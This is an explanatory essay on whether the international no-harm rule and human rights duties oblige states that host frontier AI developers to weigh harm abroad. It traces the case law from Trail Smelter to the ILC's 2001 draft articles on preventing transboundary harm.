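# The international no-harm rule and extraterritorial human rights duties applied to frontier AI

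## What are these two duties, and why are they raised about frontier AI?

The no-harm rule is a long-standing rule of international law that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to injure other states. It goes back to cases such as the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. Human rights law separately requires states to protect life, and the expert committee that monitors one of the main human rights treaties interprets this duty as covering some people outside a state's borders. Neither duty was developed for software, but in the past few years some lawyers have argued that they also apply to states that host the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

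Few states are in that position. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, and companies made over 90 per cent of all notable models that year. An edition of the chapter based on data from February 2026 has lower totals for both countries (50 and 30) but also lists models from elsewhere, with five from South Korea and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong.

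"Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and the British figure is probably misleading. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the chapter's company tallies list its research under Google. Epoch AI, the research group whose database Stanford uses, counts 42 large-scale models from the United Kingdom over the years, compared with 45 from the whole European Union. The field is even narrower when measured by computing power. Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train frontier models, found in August 2026 that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

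A host state is the state in whose territory or under whose jurisdiction a frontier developer works. The main host states are the United States and China, with the United Kingdom and France (home of Mistral AI) well behind. The issue therefore extends beyond the United States. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, overtook leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

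These models could hurt people anywhere in the world. AI agents, systems that take actions on a computer with little supervision, can write and run code. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives the example of an agent whose error opens a security hole in a program, or that an attacker turns into malware. People can die if the program runs a hospital or a power grid, which may be on a different continent from the developer. Axios reported that in April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, treats cross-border harm as built into the AI supply chain and argues that liability rules that stop at national borders are increasingly unsuited to it.

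A government has reasons to undercount such harm. Take an accident with one chance in a hundred of killing 10,000 people, and suppose that the victims would be spread evenly over the world's population. The expected toll is 100 deaths. About four of the dead would be American, about 17 Chinese, and fewer than one British. A British regulator that weighed only British lives would see less than a hundredth of the danger, but it would see most of the cost of any rule that slowed down a British company. Real victims would not spread so evenly, and governments do care about foreigners for reasons of trade, alliance or plain decency. Still, the people abroad have no vote in the host state. (China's leaders face no competitive elections, but the pressure on them also comes mostly from home.)

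International lawyers have two ways of arguing that the foreign deaths must count.

### A duty to states and a duty to people

The no-harm rule is a duty that states owe to one another. If an accident at an American AI developer killed Kenyans, Kenya would hold the claim, and the deaths would count as part of its injury. The international lawyer Caroline Foster, in *Due Regard for Future Generations?*, connects the rule with an old Latin maxim that owners should use their property without injuring that of others, and thinks it matters more as the world's population becomes more interdependent. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, has derived from the rule a more detailed duty of prevention, which requires a state to act in advance against the risk of significant harm beyond its borders. The Court developed this duty for the environment,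 most recently in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and whether it covers other kinds of harm is disputed.

Under the right to life, the state owes its duty to individuals, so in the same accident each Kenyan whose life was at stake would have a claim. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, requires the state to protect people from others, including private companies, as well as to refrain from killing them. In 2018 the treaty's expert body, the Human Rights Committee, adopted an interpretation of article 6, *General comment No. 36*. It extends this duty to protect to people abroad when the activities of a company based in the state have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on their right to life.

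However, a state owes a person duties under the Covenant only if the two stand in a legal relation called jurisdiction, and it is far from obvious that a woman in Nairobi is within the jurisdiction of the United States. Kenya does not face this problem under the no-harm rule, but that rule gives the woman no rights of her own, so she depends on her government to take up the matter.

Both lines of argument already have advocates. Coco and Dias's *Handle with Care* (2023) sets out due diligence obligations for AI under existing international law, and Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* likewise holds that governments must prevent cross-border harm when they use or regulate AI agents. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from the right to life and adds the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason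 to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It concludes that states already have an obligation to mitigate the risk of human extinction from AI.

### Treaties, custom and texts that do not bind

International obligations can come from treaties, but a treaty binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France have joined the Covenant. China, one of the two largest host states, signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the Covenant does not bind China as a treaty. There is also a treaty on AI itself, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention. Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but they find nothing in it specifically about extinction, and its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general. These gaps are part of why the argument relies on older law.

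Customary international law is unwritten and binds all states. It has two elements, a general practice among states and a belief among them that the law requires the practice, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments send condolences when a foreign president dies, but this is habit rather than law because they don't believe the law requires it. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary law on climate change binds the United States even after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

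Proving what states believe is difficult, and courts often rely on documents to do it. In its climate opinion, the Court recalled that it had once treated the adoption of a 1970 General Assembly declaration as an indication of *opinio juris*. It then relied on many binding and non-binding texts, together with state practice, to find that a duty to co-operate in protecting the environment had become custom. Relying on custom is harder for frontier AI because the practice and documents mostly concern other dangers, so anyone doing so must show that the general rule is broad enough to cover this one. Staff at the Partnership on AI, writing in Just Security, claim only that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory.

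Other relevant texts are not legally binding, such as the OECD's AI Principles and the United Nations' voluntary norms for state behaviour online. Some non-binding texts carry more weight in legal argument than their formal status suggests. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, finished a set of draft articles on preventing transboundary harm. The United Nations General Assembly only "took note" of them and did not make them a treaty, but lawyers still use them to work out what the duty of prevention contains. The Human Rights Committee's general comments and the Court's advisory opinions are also non-binding, but they are authoritative interpretations of law that may bind states.

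### What a state answers for

These two duties do not generally bind OpenAI, Moonshot AI or Mistral AI. International law places most of its obligations on states, and the Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) states that the Covenant's obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", so they do not as such operate between private parties. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to look for and prevent harm to people's rights, but a company's commitments under those principles are voluntary. Any requirements the two duties create for a developer must come through the host state's laws and regulators.

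Suppose someone in Lagos uses a Californian company's model to shut down a hospital's computers in Manila, and patients die. The United States did not attack the hospital. International law treats the conduct of a state's organs, and of people acting on its instructions or under its control, as the state's own. A private developer ordinarily falls into neither group, so its conduct would not be attributed to the United States, but that may not settle whether the United States bears any responsibility for the deaths.

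The Court addressed a version of this argument in the climate case, where some states said that private companies' emissions could not be attributed to a government. It replied that they don't need to be. If a state has a duty to regulate private actors with due diligence, its own failure to regulate them is the wrongful act. The opinion cites the Court's 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, which held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy from militants, even though their initial attack was not itself an act of Iran.

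The same reasoning would apply to AI if states first had a duty to regulate it, as the Court had already found they did for climate change. That reasoning also resolves some of the difficulty raised in the Just Security article, that an AI agent's actions are not directly attributable to any state. The article's other problem is harder to resolve, since state responsibility usually arises for harm that the state could foresee, and AI agents may do things that nobody foresaw.

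A host government also could not excuse itself by pointing to a deadlocked legislature. The Human Rights Committee holds that any branch or level of government can make the state responsible under the Covenant, and that the executive may not escape that responsibility by blaming another branch. This matters in a federal country such as the United States, where the federal government and the individual states both make rules for AI developers.

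A duty to regulate is an obligation of conduct, under which the state must make the required effort. Lawyers call the measure of that effort due diligence, roughly the efforts reasonably available to the state in its circumstances. Under an obligation of result, by contrast, the state is in breach if it fails to bring about a certain outcome. The Court has said that a state cannot be under a duty to succeed in preventing harm "whatever the circumstances". So a host state that took every reasonable precaution would not be in breach if thieves still stole a model and killed people with it.

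Conversely, a state that does nothing to prevent harm may break the law even if no harm occurs. The Court said in the climate opinion that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state, whether or not the act causes harm; causation matters when someone claims reparation for damage. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar view of article 6, which a state may violate by leaving people exposed to a foreseeable threat even if no one dies. This matters for frontier AI because the worst accidents people worry about have not happened, and a law that applied only after such an accident would do little for those killed.

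### Five ways of counting harm abroad

The question, then, is whether a host state must give weight to harm in other countries when it regulates frontier AI. Weight need not mean equal weight. A state might have to consider a death in Manila without having to treat it exactly like a death in Chicago. And there are five points at which it could do so:

- when it defines the risks that its law covers;
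- when it assesses those risks, or has developers assess them;
- when it authorises a developer to train or release a model;
- when it warns other governments of a danger;
- when it grants remedies to people who have suffered harm.

A government can do some of these and not others. Its law might define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, including those abroad, without making any official responsible for notifying other governments when a dangerous model leaks. The two duties may also call for different measures here. The Court lists notifying and consulting other states among the elements of due diligence, which fits a duty between states. The Human Rights Committee, which is concerned with individuals, refers instead to the victim's right to an effective remedy.

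## Where did the duty to prevent harm across borders come from?

Arbitrators and judges, rather than a treaty, created the no-harm rule. They developed it between 1928 and 2015 in disputes over an island, a smelter, a minefield, a pulp mill and a border river, and governments endorsed it during that period in a United Nations declaration. The early rulings mostly concerned harm that had already happened, and the duty to anticipate harm came later.

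A 1928 arbitration over Palmas, an island between the Philippines and what was then the Dutch East Indies, gave a reason for the no-harm rule. The United States thought it had acquired Palmas from Spain along with the Philippines in 1898, but in 1906 an American general visited and found a Dutch flag flying. The sole arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, awarded the island to the Netherlands because the Dutch had long acted as its sovereign without challenge. He described sovereignty as the exclusive right to act as a state within a territory, and reasoned that a sovereign must therefore protect other states' rights there, since those states have no authority to do it themselves. Huber was not applying the no-harm rule, because neither government had complained of any harm.

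### The smelter at Trail

By 1928 Canada and the United States were arguing about a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, on the Columbia River about seven miles from the border. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the two awards in which a tribunal later recounted the dispute. In 1925 and 1927 the private company that ran the smelter put up two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased its output, and by 1930 it was releasing 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State.

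A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that it was causing damage and paid some farmers. But in 1928 local people formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the private settlements stopped. By then the American government had taken up the matter with Canada.

A joint commission of the two countries recommended a payment of $350,000 for all damage up to the start of 1932, and in a 1935 treaty Canada agreed to pay it. The same treaty set up the tribunal, with one American member, one Canadian and a Belgian chairman, to decide whether the damage had continued and what the smelter should do in future. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States another $78,000 for damage to farmland, timber and other land between 1932 and October 1937, but rejected the rest of its claim. The United States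 had not proved that the fumes harmed livestock or buildings in the nearest town, and the tribunal thought that local businesses' losses from having poorer customers were too indirect to compensate. It also refused to reimburse the American government's investigation costs.

The ruling that lawyers still quote came in March 1941. The tribunal found no proof of any damage since October 1937, so it awarded no more money, but it still had to decide whether the smelter must avoid causing harm in future. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes to another state's territory or to people and property there. This rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal also held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct, although a company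 owned the smelter.

The tribunal then set detailed operating rules for the smelter. Its scientists had spent three years studying the valley's air with balloons and aeroplanes, and the tribunal used their findings to cap emissions hour by hour, according to the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air. The cap was at most 11 tons of sulphur an hour, and between 3 a.m. and three hours after sunrise it fell to zero if the air was still and the wind unfavourable. The smelter also had to cut its emissions by four tons an hour or, in bad turbulence, shut down completely if the wind was unfavourable and a recorder six miles below it showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide or more for two consecutive twenty-minute periods in the growing season. Either government could ask for changes after 1942, and a commission of scientists would decide.

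The United States had proposed a fixed payment whenever the gas exceeded a certain concentration. The tribunal rejected this because it would hamper the smelter unnecessarily. But it set a stricter standard than due diligence by providing for compensation if the fumes caused damage even while the smelter obeyed every limit. The two governments would first have to agree on how to handle such claims.

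### How much authority does the award have?

Lawyers have cited the 1941 ruling ever since, but there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Canada had accepted responsibility for the damage by treaty before the tribunal first met, so in 1938 the tribunal declined to decide whether the fumes would have violated American sovereignty without the treaty. In 1941 it went further and held that Canada had a duty to control the smelter even apart from the treaty. But Canada had not questioned the general principle, so the tribunal never heard a full argument against it.

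The tribunal also had little international law to work with, since it knew of no international decision on air or water pollution. The treaty required it to apply American law as well, and it turned to cases in which one American state had sued another in the United States Supreme Court. Both conditions in the 1941 ruling come from those cases. When Missouri sued Illinois over sewage, and later when New York sued New Jersey, the Supreme Court refused to restrain one state at the request of another unless the harm was of "serious magnitude" and the proof very strong. The tribunal thought that courts could follow such decisions by analogy where international law had no contrary rule. A critic could reply that American states share a constitution and a court with power over all of them, while Canada and the United States share neither.

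The idea that a government is responsible for what private people do on its soil was much older, though, and the tribunal pointed to decisions going back to the *Alabama* case. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva had ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million, largely for letting private shipyards supply the Confederacy with ships that attacked Union merchant vessels during the American Civil War. In 1941 the tribunal extended this idea to smoke.

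Another of its precedents concerns how much care a state owes its neighbours. The Swiss canton of Solothurn complained that a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau endangered its territory. Switzerland's Federal Court first stopped the shooting, then allowed it to resume once Aargau had improved the range. Solothurn wanted all danger removed, but the court thought this went too far and held that a range near a cantonal border needs no more precautions than one in the interior. Solothurn's people could therefore expect only as much care as Aargau gave its own people. This standard would give little protection to the neighbours of a government that protects its own citizens badly.

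### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. Two destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters. The British government counted 44 men dead and 42 injured. The dispute had nothing to do with pollution, but the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel case* contains the sentence from which the Court has since derived the duty of prevention.

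Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or had connived with Yugoslavia to have them laid. The Court found no adequate proof of either, and its judgment does not identify who laid the mines. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

The Court ruled that a state's control over its territory and waters does not show that it knew, or should have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof to the state. But because that control often prevents the victim from getting direct evidence, the Court also ruled that the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

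The circumstantial evidence against Albania was strong. Its forces had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946, when they fired towards two British cruisers, and its look-outs had orders to report every movement. When Britain later found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mining of its waters, and it opened no inquiry. The Court's naval experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours, with the nearest mine only 500 metres from the shore. They went to the spot and had a motor ship sail past without lights on a moonless night. Observers could see and hear it clearly from the monastery where Albania had kept a look-out post.

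The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania had known about the mines. Albanian look-outs had reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, which left time to warn them, but nobody did so. The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. The journal comment *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this part of the judgment. He objected that a court cannot condemn a state on probabilities.

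The Court based Albania's duty to warn on elementary considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation and an obligation that binds all states: none may "allow knowingly its territory to be used" to infringe other states' rights. This last obligation is much broader than the rule in the Trail award. It covers any kind of activity, not only fumes, and the acts of unknown people as well as those of a licensed company. But it applies only if the state knows its territory is being used this way. Albania's breach was its failure to warn, and the Court did not hold that Albania should have stopped the minelaying.

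Like Canada, Albania had conceded the principle in the case it lost. Its counsel accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to warn shipping. Neither ruling therefore settled a dispute over whether the rule exists. The concessions still support the rule, because custom depends on what states accept as law, and both governments accepted the rule against their own interest.

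The Court also unanimously found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy had swept the channel against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the mines as evidence. A state that suspects its neighbour must therefore build its case without entering the neighbour's territory to collect evidence.

### A declaration and an advisory opinion

In June 1972 governments met in Stockholm for the first large United Nations conference on the environment. Under Principle 21 of the declaration they adopted, each state has the right to exploit its own resources according to its own environmental policies, and the responsibility to ensure that activities within its "jurisdiction or control" do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

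Principle 21 went beyond both earlier rulings because it does not require that the harm be serious, that the state know of it, or that strong evidence prove it. It also refers to "activities", which draws attention to what a state permits before anything goes wrong. However, it covers only the environment, and the declaration was not binding.

The Court gave the responsibility legal force in 1996, in an opinion for the General Assembly on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It declared that international law now included a general obligation on states to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment beyond their borders. The Court did not set out the state practice behind this conclusion, which is a weakness under a strict reading of the two-part test for custom, but it has since repeated the conclusion and states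 have seldom challenged it. The opinion also describes the environment as the living space and the health of human beings, including those not yet born. On that description, damage to the environment includes harm that people suffer through their surroundings.

### The pulp mills

In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the largest pulp mills in the world on the Uruguay River, which forms its border with Argentina. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) recounts Argentina's strenuous objections. Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the use of the river before the mill began operating in November 2007. The judgment, summarised in the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), gave each side part of what it wanted.

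Argentina won on procedure. The treaty required Uruguay to tell a joint river commission about planned works. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had issued the first environmental permits for this mill, a second mill and a port terminal without telling the commission, and had failed to notify Argentina of the plans as the treaty required.

Argentina lost its claim that the mill was polluting the river, because the Court found no conclusive evidence that the discharges had done damage or that Uruguay had fallen short of due diligence. Argentina also argued that the treaty called for a precautionary approach, so Uruguay should have to prove the mill safe. The Court accepted that precaution might matter in interpreting the treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof.

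So Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty, and the mill kept running. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the Court's division between procedural and substantive obligations artificial, because it ruled out any remedy beyond "satisfaction", which here meant a formal finding of wrongdoing. Their criticism is persuasive because the purpose of notifying a neighbour is to let it influence a project before construction, and a declaration more than two years after the mill opened could not restore that chance.

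The judgment matters mainly for what the Court said about general law, which also applies to states with no river treaty. The Court traced the duty of prevention to the *Corfu Channel* sentence and concluded that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It quoted the word "knowingly" from that sentence but did not include it in the duty. The new duty is narrower in one respect, because it protects other states' environment, whereas Albania's obligation protected their rights generally.

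The Court also held that when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment, a study of the project's likely effects before it goes ahead. The Court left the content of the study to each state's own law. Once the project is running, the state must monitor its effects for as long as necessary.

### A dredger and a road

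Five years later, the International Court of Justice's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015) gave the clearest account of how the duty works in practice. The Court heard two claims together. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the San Juan River, which runs along part of their border, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica was building a road beside the river.

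The Court set out the duty as a sequence:

1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm across the border. A preliminary study is one way to do this.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other state and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

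It added that the requirement to assess applies generally to proposed activities that may have a significant adverse effect across a border, not only to industrial projects.

Nicaragua's dredging carried no risk of significant harm, so Nicaragua had no duty to go beyond the first step and do a full assessment or consult. A Nicaraguan study from 2006 had found that the work would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado River in Costa Rica, and experts for both countries later agreed.

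Costa Rica's road, by contrast, was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 of them, in places only five metres from the bank. Almost a quarter of it was to cross land that had been forest. Storms and earthquakes could send soil from its slopes into the river, and there were protected wetlands on both sides of the border. The Court held that these facts showed a risk of significant harm when construction began, whatever happened afterwards.

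Costa Rica claimed to have made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of one. It then pleaded an emergency, because Nicaraguan forces had occupied territory that Costa Rica regarded as its own. The Court did not decide whether an emergency can ever excuse a state from assessing the risk, since it found none that justified building this road without an assessment. The work was going to take years, and Costa Rica had declared the emergency only after work began. An exemption in Costa Rican law did not affect its duty under international law. Costa Rica's studies from 2012 onwards did not fulfil that duty either, because they measured the effects of stretches already built, and the duty is to evaluate the risk in advance.

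Costa Rica had therefore broken the law, but Nicaragua failed to prove significant harm, since experts estimated that the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the sediment in the river. The Court declared that Costa Rica had breached its duty but awarded Nicaragua no compensation. It also declined to order Costa Rica to stop or to bar it from carrying out future works without an assessment, although it noted that Costa Rica still had to assess any works that carried a risk.

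### Private companies, knowledge and proof

Under these cases, a state cannot avoid the duty by pointing out that a company did the damage. A private company ran the smelter at Trail, and Finnish and Spanish firms were behind the Uruguayan mills, but Canada and Uruguay had to answer for them. It is less clear when a state must act on a private project. In the 2015 case, both governments were doing the work themselves, and the International Court of Justice placed the duty to assess on "the State pursuing the activity". Uruguay had issued permits for the mills, which gave it an obvious opportunity to study the risks and tell Argentina. If a company needs no permit to train or release an AI model, the state may have no such opportunity.

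The later judgments also make it easier to hold a state responsible for a danger it did not know about. In 1949, Britain had to prove that Albania knew of the mines to hold it responsible, whereas Costa Rica was responsible because it had not tried to find out about the risk. A government can therefore no longer avoid responsibility by remaining ignorant of a risk that an ordinary inquiry would have revealed, at least where the danger is to the environment.

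Proof remains the harder problem for anyone seeking compensation. Of the environmental claims described here, only the one over Trail won money, and that tribunal had years of readings from automatic gas recorders on both sides of the border. Argentina and Nicaragua each showed that their neighbour had skipped a required step, but neither could show significant harm. If someone used a foreign AI model to carry out a cyberattack on a state's hospitals, the state might easily count the dead, but it could need the developer's records to connect the deaths to the model and then to something the host state failed to do. The Court's willingness to draw inferences against Albania would help, though a regulator may not be able to see activity on a company's servers the way Albania's look-outs could see the water.

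The Court has developed the duties to assess, notify and consult only for environmental harm, including in its 2025 climate opinion. The *Corfu Channel* sentence covers other kinds of injury, but only when the state knows its territory is being used to cause them. Lawyers who want to apply the fuller set of duties to AI therefore have to show that those duties extend beyond environmental harm, and they usually begin with the International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles.

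## What do the 2001 draft articles on prevention ask of a state?

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) are the most detailed general statement of what a state must do to prevent activities on its territory from harming another state. The United Nations General Assembly set up the Commission in 1947 and elects its members, who are legal experts and sit as individuals. The Commission codifies international law, by writing down rules that states already accept, and develops it, by proposing rules that they have not yet accepted. Barrionuevo Arévalo's *The Work of the International Law Commission* credits it with a large part in both. The 2001 articles mix the two kinds of rule, so a lawyer who relies on one of them must show that states already accept it.

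### Why prevention came first

From 1955 the Commission worked on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts, which did not cover harm from lawful activities. For example, a government may lawfully allow a nuclear power station and take every reasonable care over it, but an accident there may still contaminate a neighbouring country. In 1978 the Commission therefore opened a separate topic on liability for such harm.

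The 2001 draft articles took 23 years to finish and cover only half of the original topic. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes the disagreements. The first special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts), Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed duties to inform and negotiate with other states, but failing to meet those duties would not in itself give anyone a legal claim. Julio Barboza, who took over in 1985, at first wanted the state to pay for transboundary harm even if it was not at fault. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful.

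After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, where an American company controlled the plant, developing countries also worried that they might not know what risks multinationals were creating in their territory, or be able to control them. Barboza proposed presuming that a state knew of the risks unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not reassure them.

By 1997 the drafts on prevention were well advanced, while a few governments wanted to abandon the work on compensation. The Commission split the topic in two, made Pemmaraju special rapporteur and finished prevention first. It also put prevention first on principle, because compensation often cannot restore what an accident has destroyed. The 2001 articles therefore cover the period before the harm and leave open who pays afterwards. A state that neglects its duty of prevention may still commit a wrongful act, even though the activity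 itself remains lawful.

### A text without a treaty

The Commission wrote the articles as a draft treaty and recommended that the Assembly consider turning them into a treaty. Instead, the Assembly annexed them to a resolution in 2007 and commended them to governments. It has returned to them every few years since. The latest resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), commends the articles "once again", asks governments for further comments and defers the matter to the session that opens in 2027.

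Governments disagreed about whether the articles should become a treaty when the UN General Assembly's legal committee, the Sixth Committee, discussed them in October 2022 (*Summary record of the 18th meeting*, 2023). The American delegate wanted to keep them as "non-binding standards to guide the conduct and practice of States". Mexico, El Salvador, Portugal and Sierra Leone favoured a treaty, and Sierra Leone's delegate warned that long delays would confirm the committee's reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's work.

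Article 3 requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm, a duty that Egypt's delegate called "an established customary rule". Another delegate thought most of the text proposed new law, but still accepted a general duty of due diligence to prevent or minimise such harm. So there is more agreement on the central duty than on the procedures around it.

Pemmaraju believes that courts have since confirmed the main parts of the draft articles as customary law, at least for the environment and natural resources. He lists due diligence, prior authorisation based on an assessment of the risk, and cooperation, including informing and consulting the states at risk. He drafted much of the text, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. The International Court of Justice's river cases support him on assessment, notification and consultation. They give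 less support for authorisation, because Uruguay had licensed its mills and Costa Rica was building its own road, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state must license private projects.

Pemmaraju also relies on a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber held that states sponsoring private mining contractors must exercise due diligence, which includes precaution. A sponsoring state may not disregard plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. However, it is liable for damage by a contractor only if someone proves a causal link between the damage and the state's own failure.

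His list of confirmed duties leaves out several of the articles' more demanding provisions, including a six-month pause before authorisation, information for the foreign public and equal access to remedies. A lawyer who wanted to invoke these would have to rely mainly on treaties with similar clauses.

The United States has also become more hostile to part of the case law. In May 2026 the American deputy representative to the United Nations, Tammy Bruce, called the Court's view that states must prevent global transboundary harm "unfounded", according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* (2026). The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to eight. Bruce objected to a duty concerning global harm, so her objection does not necessarily extend to harm from a smelter or harm to a border river.

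### Which activities do the articles cover?

Four of the nineteen articles deal most directly with whether a government gives weight to people abroad. Article 2 defines the relevant risk by the harm an activity could cause in other states, and article 7 requires the government to assess that harm before authorising the activity. Article 10 lists what governments should weigh against the harm, and article 15 concerns foreigners' access to remedies.

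Article 1 limits the articles to activities that are lawful under international law and carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added the quoted words to keep the subject manageable, since a state's monetary or social policies can also hurt its neighbours. It explained in its commentary that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. A weapons depot, for example, falls within the articles because it might blow up, but not because someone might later use the weapons in a war. The main difficulty in applying the articles to frontier AI is that lawyers dispute whether this wording covers harm done through software.

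The Commission chose not to list the dangerous activities. It thought that technology would soon make any list out of date, and that the danger usually depends on how and where people carry out the activity.

The test of risk is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An operator's ignorance is therefore no defence, but a danger that nobody could have recognised at the time does not count. An activity can also come within the articles later. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and new scientific knowledge about a weakness in a structure can also bring an activity within the articles.

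Under article 2, "harm" means harm to people, property or the environment. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial. This is a lower threshold than the "serious consequence" of the Trail award. The harm must have a real detrimental effect, for instance on health, industry or farming, that can be measured by objective standards. The Commission admitted that "significant" is ambiguous and that its meaning can change as people come to value things they once ignored. In 2022, Cameroon and Malaysia asked for more precision.

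The risk itself may be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The Commission looked at the combined effect of probability and magnitude, and two invented cases show how this works:

- A chemical works has an 80 per cent chance over ten years of a leak that would kill five people across the border. The expected toll abroad is 0.8 × 5, or 4 deaths.
- A nuclear plant has one chance in 50,000 over ten years of an accident that would kill 200,000 people abroad. The expected toll is 200,000 ÷ 50,000, which is also 4 deaths.

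The articles cover both. However, the Commission excluded activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is significant but not disastrous. The articles would therefore not cover the nuclear plant if its worst accident could kill only five people abroad, which would make the expected toll 0.0001 deaths.

Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity is only the simplest way to combine them. The Commission gave no formula and did not say how large the product must be to count as significant. Two activities with the same product may also carry different duties, because the Commission expected much more care over "ultrahazardous" activities, which rarely go wrong but could do grave harm if they did. The nuclear plant would therefore probably face stricter rules than the chemical works.

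Neither sum includes deaths at home, because transboundary harm means harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, so a government that considered only the danger to its own people would not be measuring it. The two states need not share a border. The definition covers damage to a foreign ship on the high seas, for example, but excludes damage to areas that belong to no state, such as the sea around the ship. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, recalled this exclusion in a resolution.

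### Care, permission and assessment

Article 3 contains the central duty, which is one of due diligence. The state of origin, the articles' term for the state hosting the activity, must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the activity from causing significant harm in other states. Where full prevention is impossible, it must reduce the risk as far as it can.

To explain how much care the draft articles require, the International Law Commission cited the *Alabama* arbitration. Britain had argued for the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. Like the Swiss ruling on the Aargau shooting range, this definition would have entitled neighbours only to the care that a government took at home. The United States had argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter, and the Commission thought the arbitrators preferred that definition. The arbitrators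 also faulted Britain for overlooking its duty to amend laws that were too weak.

The Commission's standard is the care expected of "a good Government", in proportion to the hazard. Rich states must do more than poor ones, but even a poor state must monitor dangerous activities on its territory. The standard rises as technology and knowledge advance, and states may have to take measures before there is full scientific certainty. They must also keep looking for risky activities beyond those they already know about.

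After the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged in its dispute with Germany that it had failed to exercise due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

Article 4 requires the states involved to cooperate in good faith. Article 5 requires them to pass the necessary laws and set up suitable monitoring. When a private company runs the operations, the state must create a proper regulatory framework and apply it, but need not run the operations itself.

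Under Article 6, the state must require its prior authorisation for every activity the articles cover, any major change to one, and any change that would turn a harmless activity into a risky one. Large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity can count as a major change. Activities that began before the rules also need authorisation, although the state may give the operator time to comply and let work continue meanwhile. If an operator breaks the terms of its authorisation, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw it.

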